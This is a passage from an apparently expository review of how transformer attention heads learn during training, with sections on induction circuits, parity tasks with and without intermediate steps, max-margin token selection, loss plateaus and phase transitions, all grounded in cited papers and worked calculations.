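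A transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks can solve the task with a more general form of the induction circuit. In the first layer, each position copies the token at its parent position. The parent doesn't have to be the position just before it. In the second layer, the last position attends equally to every position whose parent's token matches the last token, and the model outputs the average of the tokens at those positions.

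If the last token is A and A's children in the sequence were B, B and C, the model gives B a probability of 2/3 and C a probability of 1/3.

Nichani and colleagues trained such transformers on sequences of 20 positions with ten possible tokens, starting with every weight at zero. The weights stayed small except in three blocks, which converged to the construction above. The first-layer block that pairs positions with positions converged to the graph's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every arrow and a 0 everywhere else.

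Their theorem concerns a reduced model in which training changes only two of these blocks, one in each attention layer. If the sequences are long enough, training brings the loss close to its minimum, and the first-layer weight on every parent is at least $1 - O(1/T)$, where $T$ is the sequence length. The trained model also predicts well on sequences generated from transition tables unlike those in training, as long as none of the tables' probabilities is too close to zero. So it has learned to use the graph to estimate a table, rather than just fitting the training tables.

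### Why the parent gets the most credit

At the start of training, the first layer attends uniformly. The second layer matches tokens so weakly that it attends almost uniformly too, and the model assigns each token a probability roughly equal to its frequency in the sequence.

Suppose the first layer now shifts a little weight at position $i$ towards position $j$. If the token at $j$ is the same as the last token $u$, position $i$ becomes a slightly better match in the second layer. The last position then reads slightly more from $i$, which raises the predicted probability of the token $w$ found there. This lowers the loss if $w$ often follows $u$, and it helps more if $w$ is otherwise rare. Nichani and colleagues average over all the possibilities and find that, up to a constant factor and a small error, the credit is

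$$c_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{u,w} \frac{\pi(w \mid u)}{\mu(w)}\; P(t_j = u,\; t_i = w)\right] - 1$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$. If $j$ is the parent of $i$, the joint probability is $\mu(u)\,\pi(w \mid u)$, and the credit becomes

$$c_{i,\text{parent}} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{u,w} \frac{\mu(u)\,\pi(w \mid u)^2}{\mu(w)}\right] - 1$$

This is the χ² mutual information between parent and child. Like the more familiar logarithmic version, it is zero when two variables are independent and grows as they become more dependent.

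For a position that is not the parent, the formula combines two different dependencies, and the credit is not itself a mutual information. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality still bounds it by an average of two:

$$c_{ij} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, I_{\chi^2}(t_i; t_{\text{parent}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, I_{\chi^2}(t_i; t_j)$$

The data processing inequality states that if one variable affects another only through a third, the two cannot share more information than the third shares with either of them. An earlier position $j$ is related to $i$ only through $i$'s parent, so $t_j$ has less information about $t_i$ than the parent does. The average on the right is therefore smaller than the parent's own information, so the parent's credit is the largest.

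A two-token example puts numbers on this. The figures below are a hand calculation from the formula, not results from the paper. Take one fixed chain in which each token differs from its parent with probability 0.1. Both tokens are equally common in the long run. Parent and child agree 90% of the time, so each of the two agreeing pairs has probability 0.45 and a ratio $\pi/\mu$ of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Each differing pair has probability 0.05 and a ratio of 0.2. The parent's credit is

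$$2(1.8 \times 0.45) + 2(0.2 \times 0.05) - 1 = 0.64$$

The grandparent agrees with the position 82% of the time, and its credit is 0.512. The great-grandparent's credit is about 0.41. Each further step back multiplies the credit by 0.8.

But a position can also attend to itself, and in this chain the credit for doing so is 0.8, more than the credit for attending to its parent. If every position reads its own token, the model predicts that the last token will repeat, which is a good guess in a chain that rarely flips. The theorem rules this out because it averages over many chains and assumes that the average transition table is uniform. Mixing in an equal share of a second chain that flips with probability 0.9 meets that condition.

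| Position read | Credit, flips 10% | Credit, flips 90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Parent | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Grandparent | 0.512 | −0.512 | 0 |
| Great-grandparent | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

In both chains, the grandparent usually has the same token as the position, so reading it favours repetition, which is wrong in the chain that usually flips. Only the parent and the great-grandparent help in both. With uniform attention over these four positions, the average credit is about 0.26, so training raises the scores of both at first. As weight moves to the parent, the average climbs towards 0.64, and once it passes 0.41, the great-grandparent's score starts to fall. This result depends partly on variation in the data, because training on only the first chain would have taught the head to attend to the wrong place.

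At a position without a parent, every credit is zero on average, and attention stays close to uniform.

The proof shows that this first stage takes at most on the order of $T^2 \log T$ steps. Most of that bound comes from dilution, because a parent starts with about $1/T$ of its child's attention, and the child supplies only about $1/T$ of what the last position receives in the second layer. In the second stage, the second layer learns to match tokens strongly, and the loss falls.

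Experiments with less restricted models mostly agree with the theorem. On 20 random graphs over 20 positions, the first layer gave parents an average weight of 0.837, leaving about a sixth of the attention for other positions. Nichani and colleagues also trained a more standard transformer, with feed-forward blocks and random embeddings, and its average attention pattern again resembled the graph. On a random graph, positions without a parent seemed to attend to the first token instead of spreading their attention evenly. This looks like an attention sink, which the reduced model doesn't predict.

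### Several parents

A token often depends on more than one earlier position, called its parents. Nichani and colleagues extended their construction to this case by giving the first layer one head per parent. The second layer attends to positions whose parents all match. In experiments with two and three parents, trained transformers learned this arrangement, with each head attending to a different parent. The heads had to start from small random weights, because identical heads receive identical gradients and stay identical. The paper does not prove that training reaches this solution.

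Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, prove convergence for several parents, but with a different training objective. If each head is rewarded for attending to positions that share a lot of information with the current one, all the heads settle on the same parent, the most informative one. Cheng and colleagues call this head collapse, and they observed it on a ten-position graph with two heads. To prevent it, they give each head a separate measure, built from the way a child depends on one particular parent. With the version based on logarithms, every head provably converges to its own parent in a number of steps polynomial in the length.

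This only partly extends the result for single parents. The training procedure estimates the information measures beforehand and maximises them directly instead of predicting the next token, so the objective already determines which head should learn which parent. Ordinary training doesn't assign parents to heads, but it may have less need to. Once one head supplies the first parent's token, a second copy adds little, so attending to the other parent should reduce the loss more. That would explain why the heads in the 2024 experiments learned different parents, though neither paper proves it.

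Cheng and colleagues also assume that each parent, taken alone, affects the child in its own distinguishable way. This excludes the case where two parents are fair coin flips and the child is 1 exactly when they differ. Together the parents determine the child, but each one alone has zero mutual information with it, so a method that looks for individually informative positions finds neither parent.

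### When no single position helps

Wen, Lin and colleagues studied larger versions of this case in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024). A parity problem has $n$ random input bits, $k$ of which sit at secret positions that are the same for every input. The answer is 1 if the secret bits contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. With secret positions 1, 2 and 4 and the input 0 1 0 1 0, the secret bits are 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is 0.

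Knowing one secret bit doesn't help to predict the answer. The other secret bits are independent coin flips, so their parity is a coin flip too, and the answer is 1 half the time whatever the known bit is. To see this for all positions at once, replace each bit $b_j$ by a sign $\sigma_j = (-1)^{b_j}$. The answer's sign is then the product of the signs in the secret set $M$, and for $k \ge 2$ its correlation with any single bit is

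$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma_j \prod_{m \in M} \sigma_m\Big] = 0$$

because at least one independent sign with mean zero always remains in the product. Even $k - 1$ of the secret bits together reveal nothing.

An untrained head that spreads its attention evenly therefore gets no first-order signal about which positions matter. On average, the gradient doesn't increase attention to a secret position any more than to an irrelevant one, and chance differences in a finite sample favour irrelevant positions as readily as secret ones. Only the combination of all $k$ bits carries the information. There are 27,405 ways to choose 4 positions out of 30, and about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 out of 100.

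This changes if the training text includes intermediate steps as well as the answer, as in chain-of-thought data. For the input above, the steps are the running parities 0, 1 and 0. Each depends on only two tokens, the previous running parity and one new secret bit. The next token equals the new secret bit if the previous running parity is 0, and the opposite bit if it is 1. Given the current token, one input position now predicts the next token perfectly, and the others are uncorrelated with it.

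The conditioning on the current token is essential, because the secret bit on its own still has no correlation with the next running parity. Wen and colleagues trace how a one-layer transformer gets past this in three phases:

1. *The feed-forward block finds the secret bits.* Attention starts uniform. The block's random starting weights activate a different set of neurons for each combination of position and current bit, so it behaves like a separate linear function for each combination. Within each one, the secret bit does correlate with the next token, and the function's weights begin to align with that bit's embedding.
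2. *Attention concentrates.* What the head reads from the secret position now lowers the loss, so that position earns more credit than the others. Its score rises until it has nearly all the weight.
3. *The feed-forward block learns the output.* It combines the current running parity with the retrieved bit to give the next one.

After training, every attention weight is within $1/n^8$ of 1 for the right position and within $1/n^8$ of 0 for all others. When $k$ is slightly smaller than $n$, by a factor between the fourth and fifth power of a logarithm, the model reaches perfect accuracy with a number of samples that grows almost linearly with $n$.

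Without the steps, the same architecture can still represent the solution, but training needs a number of samples exponential in $k$ to do better than guessing. Wen and colleagues derive this from a limit on memory rather than from the missing correlation. Identifying the secret positions requires keeping information about many samples, and a model with too few parameters cannot store it. The bound therefore applies only to models that are small relative to $nk$ and that see each example a fixed number of times.

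Their experiments used the standard GPT-2 architecture and fresh data at every training step. With 100 input bits, four or more secret bits, and no intermediate steps, a model with one layer and one head had not learned the task after 10 million samples. With intermediate steps, it learned the task for every size they tried, from 20 to 100 secret bits, and the number of samples it needed grew roughly linearly. In a trained model with 40 input bits and 20 secret bits, each output step attended mainly to its own secret bit.

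Repeating the data makes the problem learnable even without steps. On a problem with 20 bits, 6 of them secret, most models learned the task from 10,000 examples, about 1% of all possible inputs, when they saw each example up to 1,000 times. With steps, 5 passes were enough. In a run on 50,000 examples without steps, attention grew more concentrated while the loss stayed flat, and then the loss dropped. The same model failed on a million examples, and its attention stayed diffuse. A lack of data is unlikely to explain the failure, since there are only about a million possible inputs. The failure is consistent with concentrated attention being necessary here, but it doesn't show why attention stayed diffuse.

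Wen and colleagues looked for the same effect in GSM8K, a set of school math problems with worked solutions. They measured the entropy of each attention row, divided by the maximum possible for a row of that length. Heads in the open-weight model Qwen2-7B had lower entropy on texts with worked solutions than on texts that gave only the final answer. Heads in Qwen2-Math-7B, a version trained further on mathematical text, had even lower entropy on the same worked solutions.

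This evidence is weaker than the parity results. For each head and each text, the measure takes the lowest entropy over all positions. In a causal model, the rows for the question are identical in both versions, so a worked solution only adds rows where low entropy can occur. Comparing the two models avoids this problem, but the mathematical model's extra training differed in more than the presence of steps. Low entropy could also come from attention sinks, and GSM8K has no known dependencies to check the patterns against.

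### Where the scores end up

Once a position has a lead in credit, its score keeps growing. The direction in which the query grows is not obvious, because many queries would give the right position the highest score in every training text. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) works out which of these queries gradient descent moves toward.

Their model has a single trainable query $p$ and classifies each text as positive or negative. Each token has a fixed usefulness, which is how far its value pushes the output towards the correct label. If $p$ already ranks the most useful token first in every text, making $p$ longer increases all the margins and moves a bit more weight to those tokens. Softmax never reaches a weight of exactly 1, so the loss can always fall a little further. The query's length grows without limit, and its direction approaches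 the solution of

$$\min_p \lVert p \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad p \cdot (k_{\text{sel}} - k_t) \ge 1$$

for every text and every token $t$ other than the selected one, where $k_{\text{sel}}$ is the selected token's key. This is the problem that a support vector machine solves, an older type of classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here, the solution separates the selected tokens from the rest with the largest worst-case score margin that a query of a given length can achieve.

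Gradient descent doesn't always select the most useful token. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that it reaches the best token from any starting point only in a very restricted case, with a single training text in which all the other tokens are equally useful. In general, it can settle on a token that is more useful than its closest competitors, which are the tokens for which the margin constraint is tight. This is plausible because the gradient includes the factor $a_{ij}$. If a better token has a millionth of the weight, the gradient on its score is close to zero, however useful the token is. A trained head may therefore attend sharply and consistently to a second-best position because of where training started.

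Real training stops after a finite number of steps, so the theorem is a better guide to the direction in which the weights move than to their final values. It also assumes that each token's contribution to the output never changes. Tarzanagh and colleagues consider training the query and output weights together, but in that case they analyse the best solutions under progressively looser limits on the size of the weights, rather than the path gradient descent takes.

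### What the proofs hold fixed

All three analyses remove parts of a transformer that would otherwise change during training.

| Analysis | Queries and keys | Embeddings | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | One merged matrix per layer | Fixed, one separate dimension per token and position | First attention layer, then the second |
| Wen and colleagues | One merged matrix | Fixed random vectors | Attention and the input weights of the feed-forward block |
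| Tarzanagh and colleagues | One query vector, fixed keys | Fixed | The query alone in the main theorems |

Merging $W_Q$ and $W_K$ into one matrix does not change which attention patterns a model can produce if the matrix is large enough, but it changes how fast the model learns. When the matrices are separate, the gradient for each contains the other as a factor, so if both start small, both learn slowly at first. With fixed embeddings, the model does not have to learn to tell tokens and positions apart. In the graph task, the second layer also starts with a slight tendency to match each token with itself. The theorem explains how this matching grows stronger but not how it first arises, although the experiments that started from zero suggest that training can find it.

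In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) train the embeddings for one step instead of assuming they are fixed. In their one-layer classifier, the first step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the output direction to each token's embedding, in proportion to how much more often the token appears in positive texts than in negative ones. In film reviews, the embedding of "excellent" would move one way, that of "awful" the other, and that of "the" hardly at all. Wu and colleagues then freeze the embeddings and train the query. If the query's direction converges, it selects the one informative token in each text with the maximum margin.

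The theorem assumes that every text has exactly one informative token, and its other conditions are far from those met in practice. Even for a single text of two tokens, the stated bound requires embeddings with more than $10^{35}$ entries. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In experiments on film and business reviews, a two-layer model with all its parameters trained to convergence similarly gave higher attention scores to tokens that were more typical of one label.

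Researchers have found it harder to avoid training in stages. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), which analyses induction heads on Markov chains, still trains the positional parameters first, without layer normalisation, then freezes them and trains a single number that sets the strength of attention. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) instead study the path the weights take during training. For a minimal task and a modified transformer, they prove that the weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace, and they observe that three of those dimensions account for the induction head's emergence. The time until it emerges grows with the square of the context length, close to the $T^2 \log T$ bound for the graph task.

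*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) compares ordinary joint training, in which all the parameters change at every step, with staged training, which trains the output layer, then attention, then the output layer again. The staged order is much like that of the phases in the parity proof. In the joint run, the output layer began to separate the classes while attention barely changed. Attention started to shift noticeably at around step 31 and had nearly saturated by step 127. This supports the idea that a head needs a useful output before it can learn which positions to attend to. But the paper's proof covers only the staged version, and the authors state that it cannot explain why attention lags in joint training.

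With more layers, training can also reach more than one solution. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports 12 training runs of a three-layer transformer with one head per layer, each from a different random start, on sequences in which each token depends on the one before it. Three induction circuits compete in this model, and tracking which parts of the circuits grew together showed which one won in each run. The dependency between positions is the same whichever circuit wins, so knowing it is not enough to predict which heads will do the retrieval.

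## Why do retrieval patterns often appear suddenly in training?

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues followed language models through training and found that induction heads formed within a short stretch early on, rather than improving steadily from the first step. During the same stretch, the models became sharply better at using earlier text to predict later text. This happened at every size they examined, as long as the model had at least two layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still lists this shared timing among the evidence that induction heads support learning from context.

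A common way to track induction heads is to give the model a string of random tokens twice. A head's prefix-matching score is the average weight it puts, during the second copy, on the position an induction head should attend to. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) plots this score during training alongside the head's direct contribution to the correct logit, the model's accuracy, and the average rank of the correct token among all 50,257 in the vocabulary. A jump in accuracy alone could be an artefact, since accuracy doesn't change when the correct token climbs from last place to second. But the rank, which does reflect that climb, also changed abruptly at about the same time as the prefix-matching score, and accuracy followed slightly later.

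### Patching in attention from a later checkpoint

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the new attention patterns cause the new abilities. The experiments used Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that started from different random weights. In one task, the model reads a series of numbers that ends in 9, then the same series again up to the 8, and has to predict the 9. The ability counts as acquired at the first checkpoint where the correct token is the model's top prediction.

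All twenty runs at the two largest sizes acquired the retrieval pattern, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between runs of the same size. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

How sudden the change looks depends partly on how it is measured. After step 512, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so a change that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous. Measuring probability also exaggerates jumps. With two candidate tokens, the correct token's probability rises from 2% to 98% as its logit goes from 4 below the other's to 4 above.

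To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues ran the first successful checkpoint on the prompt and recorded every head's attention pattern. They then ran the previous checkpoint on the same prompt, forcing one head at a time to use its recorded pattern and leaving everything else unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token, then imposed the patterns of up to 16 top heads together. The earlier checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance with all 16 patterns, and less with fewer. The 16 heads included a previous-token head and a head that attends to the token the model should copy, both of which had attended almost uniformly in the earlier checkpoint.

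The patch changes only the attention weights, so the earlier checkpoint must already have had OV circuits and later layers that could use the right information once a head fetched it. This is good evidence that attention was limiting the ability. However, the researchers chose the heads on the same prompt they then tested, which makes a large effect more likely, and they left out heads that were turning into attention sinks. The patch also gives the copying head the later model's attention pattern, so that head no longer needs the previous-token head to find its target. The experiment therefore can't show which part of the circuit developed late.

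The result held for three more tasks: completing a word that had occurred earlier, continuing a numbered list, and naming the recipient in the sentences about Mary and John. In the Mary and John case, one head corrected an existing pattern. Before the jump, the last position put significant weight on "John", and afterwards it put most of its weight on "Mary". Each test used a single prompt, because a model can start to succeed on different prompts for the same task at different times. For pairs of copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter model, the two sets of 16 heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for random sets.

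### Learning a known pattern row by row

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained models on data where there is one. In their linear-map task, the model reads 16 random bits and then predicts 16 output bits. Each output is the parity of three inputs, which are marked by 1s in that output's row of a matrix $A$ that stays fixed throughout a run. The model has to solve 16 small parity problems at once, without the intermediate steps that made larger parity problems easy in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

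In a one-layer transformer with eight heads, the loss stayed flat for long periods between sharp drops. Each drop came when the model learned one row of $A$. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, the attention entropy of two heads fell together as their attention shifted from a roughly uniform spread to the inputs in that row. The order and timing of learning the rows varied with the random initialization.

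This also helps explain why a language model's overall loss usually falls smoothly. If a model acquires thousands of small abilities at different times, each with its own drop in loss, the drops add up to what looks like a smooth curve. Baherwani and colleagues interpret their results as support for this idea, which others had proposed earlier.

Adding a multiple of $A$ to every head's scores before the softmax let the model learn the task almost immediately. With eight relevant inputs per output instead of three, the unaided model had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps, while the model with the added scores converged in under 1,000. The large speedup is not surprising, since $A$ contains the secret positions and finding them is most of what the model has to learn in this task.

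How hard the pattern is to find depends on how long the input is and how many positions matter. The middle column of the table gives the number of possible sets of positions, which helps explain the results in the last column.

| Input bits | Ways to choose half of them | What models learned within 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | Maps with any number of relevant inputs |
| 16 | 12,870 | Maps with few or many relevant inputs, with trouble around half |
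| 32 | About 601 million | Almost only maps with one relevant input or all 32 |

There are 32 ways to choose one input out of 32, but only one way to choose them all. An untrained head also roughly attends to all the inputs already.

Longer sequences can be harder to learn from even when the pattern is simple. In a second task, each sequence shows a row of coloured cells changing over time. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, and the model must infer the rule from the sequence. The right pattern is always a window of three cells in the previous state. The plateau grew with the length of the row, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues added the true pattern to the scores, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every length. They kept the number of tokens per batch constant, so longer rows also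 meant fewer sequences per step, which may explain part of the difficulty.

Models with more heads reached a lower loss on both tasks, possibly because each extra head is another chance to find the right pattern. But the relevant positions in both tasks are fixed in advance, while an induction head finds its target by content. Baherwani and colleagues caution that heads that rely on content may develop differently.

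### Progress during the plateau

A flat loss curve doesn't mean that attention has stopped changing. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a small transformer to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The first output is just a copy of the first number. Since the task fixes the set $\Omega$ of position pairs that matter, they could measure what share of the attention went to them:

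$$\text{APM} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} |a_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)} |a_{ij}|}$$

They call this the attention progress measure. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely moved, but the measure rose noticeably. Over the whole run, the measure rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, while the loss fell abruptly.

During the plateau, the model had learned only the easy part, copying the first number, and tended to repeat the same output token. Its final-layer vectors at different positions had become almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Gopalani and Hu traced this to the attention layer because the vectors were still distinct before it and nearly parallel after it. They also found repetition and near-parallel vectors early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, another open family of language models.

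They then multiplied the attention weights on the correct positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 shortened the plateau, and factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened it.

Their model uses linear attention, which uses the scores directly as weights, without a softmax. These weights can be negative, so the formula takes absolute values. They chose linear attention to rule out the small gradients of softmax as the explanation for the plateau. The plateau still appeared, so softmax can't be its only cause. Gopalani and Hu report similar results for softmax models.

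Linear attention makes the multiplication harder to interpret. Because the weights don't have to sum to 1, multiplying some of them by 10 also makes the head's output larger, which could speed up learning by itself. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They froze the embeddings and the query and key matrices from a fully trained model and trained the remaining parts from scratch. Learning was much faster and had no significant plateau. Starting with the trained feed-forward block or the trained embeddings instead did not remove the plateau.

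### How gradual growth produces a sudden drop

In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analyse a model simple enough to solve. Each sequence contains several random vectors, one of which also carries a signal. The model must output that vector, whatever its position in the sequence. It has several softmax heads, each with one trainable vector for scoring positions, and it averages their outputs.

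In one version, the signal has a constant part and a second part that is added in half of the sequences and subtracted in the other half. All the heads can use the constant part in the same way. But a head that gives high scores to the second part when it is added will give low scores when it is subtracted, so the heads do better if some handle the first case and others handle the second.

Training has two phases. First, all the heads align with the constant part, which takes about the same time however many dimensions $D$ the vectors have. Then the heads separate, which they can do only because they started with small random differences. The time until they separate increases with $\log D$. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions and two heads, the first phase took about 1 unit of time, and the heads began to separate after around 10 units.

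A later paper from the same laboratory, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), *Attention Head Specialization*, gives the growth law for a version without a constant part. A head's alignment $m$ with the strongest part of the signal grows exponentially at first,

$$m(\tau) = m(0)\, e^{C\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is training time and $C$ measures how steeply the loss curves downwards at the starting point. With 10,000 dimensions, a random start gives an alignment of around 0.01. At a constant growth rate, going from 0.01 to 0.1 takes just as long as going from 0.1 to 1. Near the starting point, the reduction in loss is proportional to $m^2$. If that held all the way, the loss would have made only 1% of its improvement when the alignment reached 0.1. The loss curve would look flat and then drop, even though the weights had been growing steadily the whole time.

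This also fits Gopalani and Hu's finding that a quantity close to the attention weights can show progress before the loss does. Their task and model differ, so the match is only qualitative.

### Phase transitions in the amount of data

In physics, a phase transition is a change in a system's behaviour at a critical value of some quantity, such as the temperature at which water boils. The system's state jumps at a first-order transition, while at a second-order transition it begins to change at a sharp threshold but does so continuously. Two 2026 papers apply this idea to attention, with the amount of training data in place of temperature. They compare models trained separately on datasets of different sizes, so the transitions they describe don't happen during a single training run.

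In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) study a single head that must output the token at the previous position, which is the first half of the induction circuit. They calculate which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and a preference for small weights. With softmax, the two main candidates are near-uniform attention and copying from the previous position. The most probable pattern switches from near-uniform attention to copying at about 300 training sequences, where the loss drops discontinuously. Networks they trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, closely matched the calculation.

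The softmax formula helps explain why there is little middle ground. With 25 positions, a head with no score margin gives the right one a weight of 0.04. A margin of 1 raises this only to 0.10, while a margin of 5 raises it to 0.86. Larger margins need larger weights, and the preference for small weights makes the cost grow with the square of the margin. Patterns in between pay part of that cost but gain little accuracy, so they lose to one or other of the extremes. The margin needed for a sequence of length $L$ grows roughly with $\ln L$, so its cost grows with $\ln^2 L$. This is where the logarithm comes from in the amount of data required:

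$$P^* \sim L \ln^2 L$$

With linear attention, the head first ignores the context. After a second-order transition, it attends to all positions equally, and as the dataset grows, the copying pattern gradually replaces this uniform attention. Copying also needs more data, on the order of $L^{3/2} V^{1/2}$ sequences for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that the copying ability of a softmax model appears without warning. Their comparison across datasets supports this, because a model trained on slightly too little data shows no sign that slightly more would be enough. Within a single training run, however, a model can still change internally before the loss drops. The weights move in small steps, and the progress measure in Gopalani and Hu's experiments rose before the drop. The difference between varying the dataset size and following a single run also explains how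 linear attention can change gradually with the size of the dataset and still produce a sudden drop in loss during training.

Catteau and colleagues also use softmax but find second-order transitions. As the amount of data grows, their heads begin to recover the strongest part of the signal at one threshold, the next strongest at another, and so on. Softmax alone therefore doesn't make a transition first-order. In the limit they analyse, the same curvature $C$ determines both how much data makes specialisation favourable and when specialisation occurs during training. This connects the two kinds of sudden change, but only for very strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and very small starting weights.

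With weak regularisation, they also found a range of dataset sizes in which two heads differ only because each has fitted different noise in the training data. Neither head has learned the part of the signal that would make the difference useful, so distinct attention patterns alone don't show that heads have specialised in anything real.

To test the idea on language, Catteau and colleagues trained a small version of BERT, a model that fills in masked words, on datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences. They measured how often the best head's strongest attention link connected a word to its syntactic parent. This rate rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes. A model trained on a large enough dataset also showed a sudden drop in loss during training, while models trained on small datasets overfitted without such a drop. The dataset size at which the heads emerged depended partly on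 the learning rate, because the researchers stopped each run at its lowest validation loss.

### What speeds up or delays formation

An induction circuit has several parts, and the loss doesn't fall much until all of them work. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2024) studied this in a two-layer transformer. Each input contained two handwritten characters with random labels, then another character from one of the same two classes, and the model had to give the matching label. The model first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gave it 50% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed there for a while, then quickly rose to almost 100%.

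Singh and colleagues held chosen internal quantities at fixed values throughout training, a method they call clamping, and watched how the rest of the model developed. They identified three subcircuits that each evolve smoothly but together produce the sudden change. One copies the label to the output, a step that earlier work had often assumed was easy. Smooth changes could combine into a sudden one if the effect on the output were the product of the three subcircuits' strengths. The effect would then be 0.8% of its maximum with each strength at 20%, 12.5% at 50%, and 73% at 90%.

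Extra heads speed up learning even when the task doesn't need them. Singh and colleagues trained the model with only one of its eight second-layer heads active, and repeated this for each head. Every head could learn the task alone, but the loss dropped later than with all eight. The data also affected the timing, because different subcircuits depended on different data properties.

For language models, Aoyama and colleagues found that two training settings predict when induction heads start to form. With $B$ sequences per batch and $C$ tokens per sequence (here not the curvature), the number of weight updates needed is about

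$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

The table gives some values calculated from this formula. The last row roughly corresponds to Pythia's settings.

| Sequences per batch | Tokens per sequence | Updates | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 407 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

With larger batches, the heads appear after fewer updates but more tokens. The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding model size didn't significantly improve the prediction. The timing varied little across three random starts in the settings that Aoyama and colleagues repeated.

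This seems to contradict Baherwani and colleagues, who found that timing varied widely between runs and was earlier in larger models, but the two groups measured different events. Aoyama and colleagues recorded when the best head's prefix-matching score began to rise, while Baherwani and colleagues recorded when a model first answered a particular prompt correctly. Heads might start to form at about the same time in all models and become reliable enough to determine the answer sooner in larger ones, but neither group tested this. Baherwani and colleagues' repetition task may also need more than a basic induction head, since a number in the series can have several earlier matches.

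Repetition in the training text also affects whether and how sharply induction heads form. When Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch and context sizes fixed and selected text with more repeated token pairs, the attention score rose more steeply and reached a higher level, but it didn't start to rise significantly earlier. No induction heads formed when there were too few repetitions or when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter. In artificial data, how often pairs recurred and how reliably the first token of a pair predicted the second both mattered.

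Training first on a different kind of data may also help. Baherwani and colleagues trained models on artificial bracket sequences or cellular automata before ordinary text. In four runs with different random starts, the ability to complete a repeated word tended to appear earlier, even counting the extra training. The ability to continue a numbered list didn't consistently benefit.

Other parts of the model can delay the development of retrieval heads by making them less necessary. Many recent language models are hybrids, in which some layers use full attention and others use a more efficient mechanism, such as a sliding window that covers only the most recent tokens. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, trained hybrids with windows of 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens. Long-range retrieval happened mainly in the full-attention layers,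 and the retrieval heads there developed noticeably more slowly with the largest window. Their attention stayed diffuse for longer, and their query and key matrices took longer to approach their final values.

Qiao and colleagues call this Large-Window Laziness. If a wide local window already provides most of what the model needs to predict the next token, attending to more distant positions reduces the loss only a little, so the full-attention heads get a weaker training signal to learn to do so. To check this, they measured how strongly Llama 3.1 8B's predictions respond to tokens at different distances. The influence was still substantial between 512 and 2,048 tokens back and levelled off at a low value beyond that. A 2,048-token window would therefore cover most of the useful information, while a 128-token window would leave much of it to full attention.

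The evidence for the mechanism is indirect, because the distance profile comes from a different model and the tracking covers only the top two retrieval heads in each hybrid. The effect also shrank with more training, and the hybrids eventually reached similar long-context performance. The largest model in the study had 0.66 billion parameters. At that size, Qiao and colleagues also removed the position encoding from the full-attention layers of the hybrid with the 128-token window. Its average score on needle-in-a-haystack tests at 16,000 tokens rose from 65.9 to 82.3.

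## How is an attention pattern compared with known dependencies?

Nichani and colleagues constructed the hidden graph, so they could measure how much weight trained heads gave to parents in it, which averaged 0.837. With ordinary text, a researcher first has to establish which positions matter, then choose a measure of agreement and a baseline. A poor choice at any of these steps can make an unremarkable head appear to match the dependencies closely.

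### Setting up the comparison

The researcher first writes the ground-truth dependencies as a matrix $D$ with the same shape as the attention pattern. The entry $D_{ij}$ is 1 if the computation at reading position $i$ depends on position $j$, and 0 otherwise. The researcher should do this before anyone looks at the model, because afterwards it's easy to think of a reason why a head might attend to almost any word.

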